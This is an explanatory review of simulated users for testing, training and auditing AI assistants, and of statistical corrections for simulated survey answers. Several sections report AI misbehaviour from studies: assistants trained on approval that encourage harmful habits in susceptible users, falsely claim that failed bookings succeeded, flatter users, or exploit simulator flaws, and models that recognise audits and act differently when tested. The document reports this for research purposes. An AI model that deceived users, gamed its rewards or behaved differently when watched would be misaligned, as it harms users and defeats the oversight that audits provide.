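*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. In earlier role-play tests, simulated customers had proved too cooperative, but the people in those tests were pursuing assigned goals. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The conversation ended in payment in 793 cases.

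Chen tested a customer simulator on 374 real conversations, about half of them with buyers, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a language model received the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. A language model with a different prompt then classified both this message and the customer's real one as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Because the simulator always continued from the real conversation, its early mistakes couldn't affect later comparisons.

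| Customers | Stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not buy | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Did not buy | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Did not buy | Deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Bought | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Bought | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" Chen also scored the stages from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding, and subtracted each real score from the simulated one. A positive result means the simulated parent was closer to deciding than the real one.

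| Simulator's prompt | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
| Says that customers may be uninterested or impatient | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

The second prompt reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04 but barely changed the difference between the groups. Exaggerating every customer's interest by the same amount would not affect that difference, so Chen took what remained as evidence of a deeper failure. Chen concluded that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be uninterested, and that prompting can't solve this.

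### What a perfect simulator would score

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulator's input doesn't show who will eventually buy. Suppose 200 customers have identical profiles and identical conversations so far, and half of them will buy. In their next message, future buyers are slightly more likely to show they are considering the purchase (3 points), and future non-buyers are slightly more likely to resist (0 points).

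| Customers | Considering | Resisting | Real average | Perfect simulator's average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not buy | 45% | 55% | 1.35 | 1.50 | +0.15 |
| Will buy | 55% | 45% | 1.65 | 1.50 | −0.15 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

Given the same profile and conversation 200 times, a perfect simulator writes considering messages half the time and resisting messages the other half, which exactly matches the customers as a whole. But sorting the customers by whether they later bought makes the simulator's messages look too keen for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers, with a difference of 0.30.

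If the simulator were also 0.24 points too keen with everyone, its errors would be +0.39 and +0.09, almost the same as Chen's results with the plain prompt. If it were 0.04 points too reluctant with everyone, they would be +0.11 and −0.19, close to the results with the second prompt. A perfect simulator could therefore also produce the difference between the errors, and the difference could persist under a new prompt. The example assumes a difference of 0.30, however, so it doesn't prove that Chen's simulator had no other fault.

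Researchers who evaluate forecasts know this problem well. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, the forecasts are accurate overall but look too low on every wet day and too high on every dry one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns against grouping forecasts by outcome and recommends grouping them by prediction. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even a simple split by outcome biases the evaluation.

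The difference between buyers and non-buyers also grew during the conversations, from 0.05 at the first point to 0.15 and then 0.71. Chen interprets this as a failure that builds up. But a perfect simulator could show the same growth, because the buyers' conversations end at payment and their late messages often reveal a decision that the simulator has to guess.

The simulator may still have failed to use clues available to it. Its simulated customers resisted at almost the same rate in both groups, 13.5% and 13.6%, while real non-buyers resisted 9 points more often than buyers. Some of that gap was presumably predictable from earlier messages, for instance when a parent had already brushed off the agent several times. To test this, Chen could train a separate model on other conversations to estimate each customer's chance of buying from the messages so far. Comparing real and simulated replies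 among customers with similar chances would show whether the simulator fails to use such clues.

### The findings that hold up

The simulator's average keenness is better evidence because it doesn't depend on sorting customers by outcome. Buyers make up 28% of all the conversations but a larger share of Chen's sample. Reweighting the errors to correct for this gives an average of +0.31 with the plain prompt and +0.02 with the second prompt. The plain simulator was clearly too keen, and the second prompt may have fixed most of the problem. Simulated customers were also too keen when a different company's model wrote the messages, and when one classified them. No people have checked the classifications yet.

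Simulated customers, like real ones, are also more likely to consider a purchase after a sales pitch, because the simulator's input shows whether the agent has just made one. After a pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the purchase, against 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. A company that used this simulator to compare a pushy agent with a patient one would overrate the pushy agent. Chen reports these figures only for the plain prompt, so they don't show whether the second prompt would fix this too.

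Despite its title, the study didn't test whether simulated customers leave. Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had sent one, so a customer who stopped replying never counted as leaving. A test of leaving would have to record whether the customer replied after each message from the agent, and let the simulator stop replying too.

All of this evidence comes from one author and one company, and the matchmaking service won't release the raw conversations. Parents who negotiate for their children may also refuse more indirectly than other customers.

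### What records can't show without random assignment

Chen's records can't show how well pitches work on real people. The agent presumably pitched when customers already seemed interested, so the 45% who then considered buying might have done so without the pitch. To measure the effect, the company would have to decide at random when the agent pitches.

The effect of experience is similarly hard to separate from differences in who stays. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was 3 points within the same kind of task and 4 points after further adjustments. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, but Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may always have been different and that people who quit aren't in the data.

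Other records can also miss people who leave. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that forum posts about model changes by people who use chatbots as companions jumped when GPT-5 was released. Some posters discussed moving to another service, but the posts don't record anyone who left without posting. In WildChat, people whose first few conversations were more varied kept using the chatbot for longer, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim that variety made them stay.

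Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from an AI. Chat logs couldn't have shown this, because they don't record what people do after they stop using the assistant.

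The trial of checking habits suggested earlier would have to assign error rates at random and run for several months. Jahani and colleagues assigned models at random but only for a single session, while the longer studies didn't vary the assistant's error rate. The trial would also have to measure quitting as a separate outcome. If 30% of people quit using the worse assistant and only 10% quit using the better one, the remaining users in the two groups are no longer comparable, despite the random assignment.

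## Training and auditing assistants with simulated users

To evaluate an assistant, a developer needs a simulator that accurately reproduces how people respond to that one assistant. For training, the simulator must stay accurate as the assistant repeatedly changes towards whatever scores well with the simulated users. Chen's simulated parents, for example, responded too eagerly to sales pitches. That flaw distorts one agent's score in an evaluation, but in training it would lead the agent to pitch more and more, until its conversations no longer resembled those used to compare the simulated parents with real ones.

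Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe a distribution shift that training the assistant causes. As the assistant changes, its conversations become unlike those in the simulator's logs, the simulated replies become less realistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

### The training loop

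Developers usually train on simulated users with reinforcement learning, a method that makes an assistant's higher-scoring behaviour more probable. Suh and colleagues used this loop:

1. The developer picks a user's goal, such as making a text more concise, and gives it to the simulator but not to the assistant.
2. The simulator and the assistant take turns writing, until the simulator ends the conversation or the user has sent five messages.
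3. Two other language models read the conversation and the goal, and each scores the assistant from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. The software compares the rewards of several conversations and adjusts the assistant's internal numbers, so that replies like those in the better conversations become more probable.
5. The developer repeats this with new goals until the average reward stops rising on goals kept out of training.

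Here the simulated user only creates the situation and separate judges supply the reward, but in other versions the simulated user's own reaction is the reward. Naous and colleagues trained assistants on their simulator's satisfaction after each reply. These assistants did better than ones trained on an outside judge's scores, and training them took much less computing. But another language model did the final scoring, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer these assistants.

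### What a high simulated score is worth

Write $V$ for an answer's value to real users and $\varepsilon$ for the simulator's error, so that the simulated score is $S = V + \varepsilon$. Centre both on zero, so that an average answer has a value of 0. If the two are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected value of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

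An answer's expected value is its score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If value and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the assistant moves into new conditions where the variance of the error is four times that of value, an answer with the same score has an expected value of 0.6.

The scores also rise when the error grows. Suppose value has a variance of 1 and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers.

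| Variance of the simulator's error | Average score of the chosen answer | Its expected value to real users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

A developer who saw the score climb from 3.5 to 5.6 would think training was going well, even though the chosen answers had become less useful. Reinforcement learning favours high scores in a similar way, though it doesn't pick one answer in 100.

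Some simulator errors don't harm training. The inflated ratings that Zhou and colleagues found in customer service wouldn't affect training if every reply gained the same amount, because training depends on differences between replies. If errors are independent of an answer's value, the chosen answer is still better than average in expectation. Selection gives worse-than-average answers only when the simulator overrates answers that are bad for people. For example, if value and error are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and 4, and a correlation of −0.75, an answer with a score (value plus error) of 3 has an expected value of −0.75.

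Developers met this problem before they trained on simulated conversations. They had long paid people to compare pairs of answers, then trained a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. Language models later took over much of the comparing. When an assistant is trained to score well on a reward model, its score can keep rising after the real quality of its answers has stopped improving or begun to fall, which is called reward over-optimisation. Language-model judges add their own biases, such as a preference for long answers.

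The problem remains, but developers now limit it by scoring against detailed checklists and using several judges. Suh and colleagues used two judges for training and three different ones for testing. Testing with different judges can reveal that an assistant has learned one judge's quirks, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, and it doesn't make the simulated user more realistic.

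### When a release changes the users

Real users also change their behaviour after a release, and the new behaviour becomes the data for the next round of training. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

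They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. With $\ell(Z; \theta)$ for the model's error on a case $Z$, the performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

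A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its deployment produces, so that retraining on those data would not change it.

In an invented version of the bank example, the actual default rate is 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts. When the bank predicts 5%, 7.5% of customers default. When it retrains and predicts 7.5%, 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, where it matches the actual rate. But the bank's average squared error would be lower if it predicted that nobody would default. Only 5% would then default, and the error would be 0.05 instead of 0.09. The bank can therefore reduce its error by changing how its customers behave as well as by predicting their behavior better. An assistant trained on ratings may similarly be able to raise them by changing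 its users, for example by making them easier to please.

Retraining converges in this example because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of real risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function has a suitable shape; otherwise it may never converge.

For an assistant, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ corresponds to Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$. Training against a simulator fitted to old logs optimizes the new assistant for the old assistant's users. The developer then has to release the new assistant, wait for people to adapt, collect new logs and fit a new simulator. The training loop alone doesn't include these steps, because the simulator stays fixed while the assistant changes.

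The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, but visitors to Chatbot Arena became harsher towards unchanged models. Even where the assumption holds, every round of retraining needs a real release. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents methods that find stable models with exponentially fewer releases, without assuming that similar models lead to similar data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize retraining loops.

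Suh and colleagues suggest occasionally collecting new human conversations during training and updating the simulator with them. They also suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only the next few messages, so errors have less time to build up. If the simulated part is too short, though, the assistant may never learn that a question asked now can help several messages later.

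### Role-playing and fine-tuned simulators

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues reported a direct test of how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. The first simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user. Two others were meant to make the role-play more realistic, one by using real opening messages and the other by using random personalities, such as an impatient user. The last was the same language model, fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat.

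They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. Each person chose the better reply for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply each time.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
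| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs. trained on role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The assistant trained on role-play improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 with its own simulated users, but people could barely tell it apart from the untrained one. It had evidently learned to do well in conversations unlike those that real users have.

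Suh and colleagues recommend testing each assistant with simulators it didn't train on. In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the untrained assistant scored 60.9, the one trained on role-play scored 72.9, and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. The right assistant scored highest, but role-play training also raised the score by 12 points without a gain that people noticed, so the test is better for rejecting an assistant than for approving one.

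To test changed conditions, they also fine-tuned another simulator on later WildChat logs, mostly from people using the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The assistant trained on the earlier fine-tuned simulator still came first, with 82.8 points against 76.8 for the runner-up. This is encouraging for a developer whose logs are one generation out of date, although no people took part in the comparison and both sets of logs came from the same website.

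Training with a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but using a more capable role-playing model brought no clear gain. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing. It had no clear advantage over role-play in maths and coding, where success depends less on the user. The human trial covered only writing, so the advantage may be smaller for other tasks.

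A simulator trained to seem human can learn to exploit flaws in how it is scored, as an assistant can. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that exploiting a flawed measure of naturalness can make a simulator's conversations easier to recognise as simulated. Repeatedly retraining the model that judged naturalness prevented this. However, the simulator was trained with only one assistant, so its realism with much better or worse ones is untested.

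### Simulated training that helped real users

In an earlier study, training with a role-playing simulator produced a better assistant. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to play people who wanted help with documents, code or maths. To score a possible reply, they simulated the next few turns and judged how the conversation went. The reward combined success at the task with a rating for engagement and a penalty for length. A clarifying question could therefore score well if it led to a better document three messages later, even though it added nothing to the document immediately.

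In a test with 201 people, each spent at least eight turns writing a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the version trained with simulated users. The trained version raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. People took 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Many liked its questions, but some complained of having to repeat themselves. In a separate test, when a request was already clear, it asked a needless question about 28% of the time, compared with about 10% for the original model.

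This doesn't necessarily conflict with the role-play result of Suh and colleagues. The reward in CollabLLM encouraged asking questions, a habit that ordinary assistants lacked, and an assistant can learn that habit from a simulated user that isn't very realistic. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare simulators, so a fine-tuned one might have worked even better.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from requests for images. They started with a full description of a picture, hid up to 15 details and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. That share rose from 28% before training to 78% after when the simulated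 users were patient and the assistant was allowed one question per hidden detail.

The improvement carried over to people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants completed 456 rounds in which they tried to recreate a picture and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, answering questions increased similarity to the target by almost twice as much (0.0160 against 0.0085). Participants answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though both the questions and their answers were longer.

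The simulator was wrong, however, about when people stop answering. Pranav and colleagues also built impatient simulated users, who decided in advance how many questions they would answer, and so would answer the same number from each assistant if both kept asking. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. Their patience depended on the assistant, so the simulator's fixed patience was a reduced-form number.

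The error did little harm because the reward measured recovered facts, not how long people stayed. The assistant in the human study had also trained only on patient users. Under Marschak's maxim, the simulated user only had to answer the assistant's questions correctly. The same simulator would have predicted poorly how many questions real users would tolerate.

Other tests with people provide weaker evidence. In *UserRL* (2025), five PhD students played the user, and the assistants tended to do better with them than with simulated users. Part of the improvement came from hints, which the students sometimes gave despite instructions not to. In *StudentSim* (2026), experts preferred a tutor trained with a simulator built from real learners' data to one trained with a language model prompted to act as a student. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding, but expert ratings don't show whether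 pupils would learn more. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) warns that a tutor trained with one frozen simulated student may adapt too closely to that student's mistakes.

### Assistants that learn to flatter

The most serious risk arises when users reward an assistant for behavior that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a Llama model that had already undergone safety training. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit and approved when it encouraged the habit. In another, the assistant's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.

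Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

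Common safety tests would have missed this. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot's scores for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips instead.

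An assistant that can't tell which users want flattery may flatter everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a training environment where a simulated user's emotional reaction is the reward. By default, about a quarter of these users (24.6%) have the hidden goal of being told that they are blameless. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% and hid the users' goals from the assistant. They then tested the assistant on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

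Before training, the assistant told 34% of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seeking users in training, and stayed about the same when there were no such users. Asking for honesty made almost no difference. The rate rose by 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for people who made no request.

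The assistant could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both more often. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the users' goals during training, it instead learned to favor people who asked for validation, siding with at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. As in the earlier study, scores on common tests of flattery barely changed when goals were hidden.

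These simulations show that training on approval can produce targeted or general flattery if some users reward it. Williams and colleagues point out that a small minority of such users is enough, which is plausible. Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of users, so they can attribute the difference between their assistants to that mix. Neither study shows how many real people reward harmful advice, or whether they would still approve of it a month later. The rise of 3 to 4 points applies to one simulator and one family of assistants, not to the public.

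Zhang and colleagues took six usable released models that other researchers had trained for empathy and compared each with the model it was trained from. Five had become more likely to side with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so the simulated users may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues didn't try their own training on real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems.

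Developers can base part of the reward on facts instead of simulated users' approval. *LOGIGEN* (2026) uses a database check like tau-bench's as the reward, which would expose a false claim about a booking. This doesn't work for therapy or writing, where no database holds the right answer. A developer who uses simulated approval is choosing what share of the simulated users want flattery, perhaps without realising it. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking and publishing that share.

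### Audits with simulated users

Developers and safety institutes also use simulated users to look for misconduct before an assistant's release. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the assistant uses. Another reads the conversation and scores the assistant's conduct. The simulated user is one of the conditions that change after release, so the results predict real conduct only if the assistant would behave the same way with real people and real tools.

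Assistants can often tell an audit from a real conversation, which is unsurprising given how easily classifiers detected ConvApparel's simulated shoppers. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, showed models one of each and asked which was more realistic. Depending on the model, they picked the audit 1% to 14% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell. Revising each simulated message to make it more realistic raised the range to between 6% and 26%.

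A model may notice an audit without mentioning it, and a model that can identify an audit when asked may not notice one unprompted. The true rate of awareness is therefore probably between how often models say unprompted that they suspect an audit and how often they can identify one when asked.

A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can bias the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a model may take more harmful actions if it believes nothing around it is real, or fewer if it realises someone is testing its conduct. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services were simulated.

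Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 2% of real conversations and suspects a simulation in 40% of audits. If it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, it misbehaves in 1.2% of audits. If it instead treats the simulations it suspects as a harmless game and misbehaves in 10% of them, it misbehaves in 5.2% of audits. The rate of suspicion is the same in both cases, so measuring that rate can't show whether the audits understate or overstate misbehavior.

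Models also misbehaved differently in more realistic audits. The more realistic audits of Ahlqvist and colleagues were less blunt and developed more gradually. Overall scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 less often took drastic steps nobody had requested. Some of this change may have come from the new scenarios themselves, because the revised audits also strayed further from their original instructions.

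*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial surroundings. If the same request from a real user would make the assistant just as suspicious, the audit could still represent real use fairly. To tell the two kinds of suspicion apart, the institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code for real work.

Auditors can also begin with a real conversation and simulate only what happens next, much as Suh and colleagues propose for training. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with real work sessions and checks whether the simulated part is less realistic than the session it continues. However, the sessions have to come from assistants that people already use, so they may not include the larger jobs that people would give a more capable one.

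## Combining simulated answers with human samples

Audits that continue a real work session mix human and simulated data within one conversation. Researchers who estimate opinions and treatment effects also mix the two, usually with far more simulated people than real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two strategies. Some researchers improve the prompts or the training until simulated people seem interchangeable with real ones. Others accept that simulated answers contain errors and use human answers to measure and correct those errors.

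### Interchangeable people or corrected errors

Researchers who want simulated people to be interchangeable with real ones check the simulation against human results in one setting, then use it alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic because success in the first setting does not guarantee success in the second. A guarantee would require that the model's training text not contain the kind of study in question, since otherwise its success on known studies would overstate its accuracy on new ones. The model's errors would also have to be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. If a model overstates what Democrats give to charity and understates what Republicans give, its average error can be zero while the difference between the parties is wrong.

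Even small errors can badly distort results this way. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but an analysis that used those labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher who could be sure that a model's errors were harmless would have little need for the simulation. Testing a random selection from a full list of settings, as Manning and Horton did, is a partial exception, because the average accuracy then holds for the whole list even if the model has memorised some of it.

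The correcting strategy needs a calibration sample, a set of real human responses used to measure and correct a simulation's error. With large enough samples, the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes it less precise. This is guaranteed only for the population and conditions that the calibration sample came from.

Researchers can also use simulations only to choose which ideas to test on people. Hullman and colleagues consider this use less risky. It requires neither guarantee because the final answer comes from people, but a poor simulator may discard the best idea.

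### Prediction-powered inference

The main correction method Hullman and colleagues describe is prediction-powered inference. In an invented example, a council wants to know how many residents favour a free evening bus. It simulates 10,000 residents, and 60% of the simulated residents favour it. The council also polls 200 real residents, drawn from the same population, and simulates each of them too.

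| | Real person in favour | Real person against |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person in favour | 91 | 25 |
| Simulated person against | 9 | 75 |

Of these 200 people, 58% are in favour in the simulation and 50% in reality, so the simulation is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the simulated 60% for all residents gives a corrected estimate of 52%. The council shouldn't just report 50% because, judging by the simulation, the 200 people polled are 2 points less in favour of the bus than residents in general.

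The precision depends on how much the error varies from person to person. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the difference between the real and simulated answers is 0 for 166 people and 1 or −1 for the other 34, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard error of the correction is $0.4/\sqrt{200}$, or 2.8 points, and the 10,000 simulated answers add almost nothing to it. With the human answers alone, the standard error would be $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or 3.5 points. The council would need to poll about 300 people to get the same precision without the simulation.

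The general formula includes a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the simulation counts:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{200} - \bar{f}_{10{,}000}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the real average, and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the simulated averages for the 200 polled residents and for the 10,000. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to Lucas's policy rule.) Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives 52%, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation and gives 50%. In this example, the estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is about 0.66. It is then 51.3%, and about as precise as a poll of 355 people. When simulated answers predict individuals' real answers poorly, the best $\lambda$ is close to 0, so in large samples a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes the estimate at least as precise as the human answers alone.

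Even with unlimited simulated answers, a sample of $n$ people can be at most as informative as one of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The council's poll has a correlation of 0.67, which is optimistic. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues report, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. That is a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another project, with 100 human responses, gained up to 14%. Better models may increase these gains, but people are partly unpredictable and sometimes answer the same question differently a week later.

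Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried the correction with a very small calibration sample. They used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 4. They treated 74 of these people as a pilot and predicted the answers of the rest.

| Simulator | Average rating of false claims | After correction | Real average |
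|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, all claims at once | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.04 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, one claim at a time | 2.02 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| Fine-tuned on the 74 people | 1.57 | 1.58 | 2.04 |

The correction helped the worst of the four prompted simulators and slightly harmed the best. All four ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that the 74 people largely determined the result.

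The last row shows the easy mistake of using the same pilot to train a simulator and to correct it. The simulator can reproduce the pilot's answers, so its measured error is close to zero and the correction does nothing, although the simulator is still badly wrong about everyone else. Training on human answers can be worthwhile, since the best all-round simulator in the study was another fine-tuned one. But a developer who also wants to correct the simulator needs a second group of people for the correction.

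### A correction from the old policy

The council now decides to pay for the bus with a £40 annual charge on every household. It runs the simulation again, and support falls from 60% to 45%. Subtracting the same 8 points gives 37%. Whether 37% is right depends on how real residents react to the charge.

| Real fall in support | Real support now | Simulation's error (45%) | Corrected estimate's error (37%) |
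|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points, as simulated | 37% | 8 too high | 0 |
| 5 points | 47% | 2 too low | 10 too low |
| 25 points | 27% | 18 too high | 10 too high |

In the middle row, the correction makes a nearly accurate figure much worse. The council could poll another 2,000 residents about the free bus, but that would only give a more precise estimate of the 8-point error under the old policy. The correction is a reduced-form number, like Lucas's $\theta(\lambda_0)$. The council needs the simulation's error under the new policy, which it can measure only by asking some people about the charge.

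According to Perkowski (2025), whose results Hullman and colleagues summarise, a simulation can estimate a treatment effect without such a correction only when its average error is the same with and without the treatment ($b_1 = b_0$ in the earlier notation for experiments). In the top row of the table, the simulation is 8 points too high under both policies, so it gets the 15-point fall exactly right.

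If the old policy is the control and the new policy is the treatment, Perkowski's condition requires the simulator's error to stay the same when the policy changes. The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt this, because a simulator of old habits becomes less accurate when people drop them. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. Suppose the council's simulator is 8 points too high about both the free bus and the charge, so it gets the effect right. If the council then trains it to match opinion about the free bus perfectly, but it remains 8 points too high about the charge, its estimate of the effect will be off by 8 points.

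Equal errors in two simulated rates also cancel only when the council wants the difference between those rates. Goyal and colleagues give an example in which 30% of simulated online discussions turn into harassment without an automated calming reply and 8% do with it. If the reply never makes things worse, it prevents 73% (1 − 8/30) of the cases that would occur without it. If the simulator overstates both rates by 5 points, the real rates are 25% and 3%. The difference is still 22 points, but the reply actually prevents 88% of cases. Goyal and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard that requires both simulated rates to be close to the real ones.

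The evidence suggests that errors often do not cancel out. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that where human studies had found a directional effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Excluding human effects very close to zero, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

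Digital twins built from interviews and surveys had a similar problem in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). Across five experiments, they overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations based only on demographics. These factors probably exaggerate how badly Perkowski's condition fails, because the study measured effects in standard deviations and simulated people tend to vary less than real ones. Even a correct difference in averages would therefore look too large.

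### Simulated A/B tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Companies run many of these tests, so they often have a large stock of past human results for calibration. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, work out when those results are enough to correct a simulated test of something new. They borrow the idea of a surrogate from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks, which take years to occur. Here, the simulated response is a surrogate for the human response.

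They first learn a calibration function from past tests:

$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\; Y^* = y^*\,].$$

This is the average real response $Y$ for cases with known traits $x$ and simulated response $y^*$. Suppose that in earlier tests, headlines with a simulated click rate of 2% had a real rate of 1%, and those with a simulated rate of 4% had a real rate of 1.5%. If a new test gives simulated rates of 2% for headline A and 4% for headline B, the calibrated estimate is that B's rate is half a percentage point higher than A's. The raw simulation overstates A's rate by 1 point and B's by 2.5, so it fails Perkowski's condition, but the calibrated estimate can still be right.

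The method relies on two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** once the simulated response and the known traits are taken into account, the version a person saw provides no further information about the real response. This fails if headline B comes with a striking photograph that the language model never receives.
- **Comparability:** the relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the past tests as in the new one. This fails if readers have since grown tired of headlines like B.

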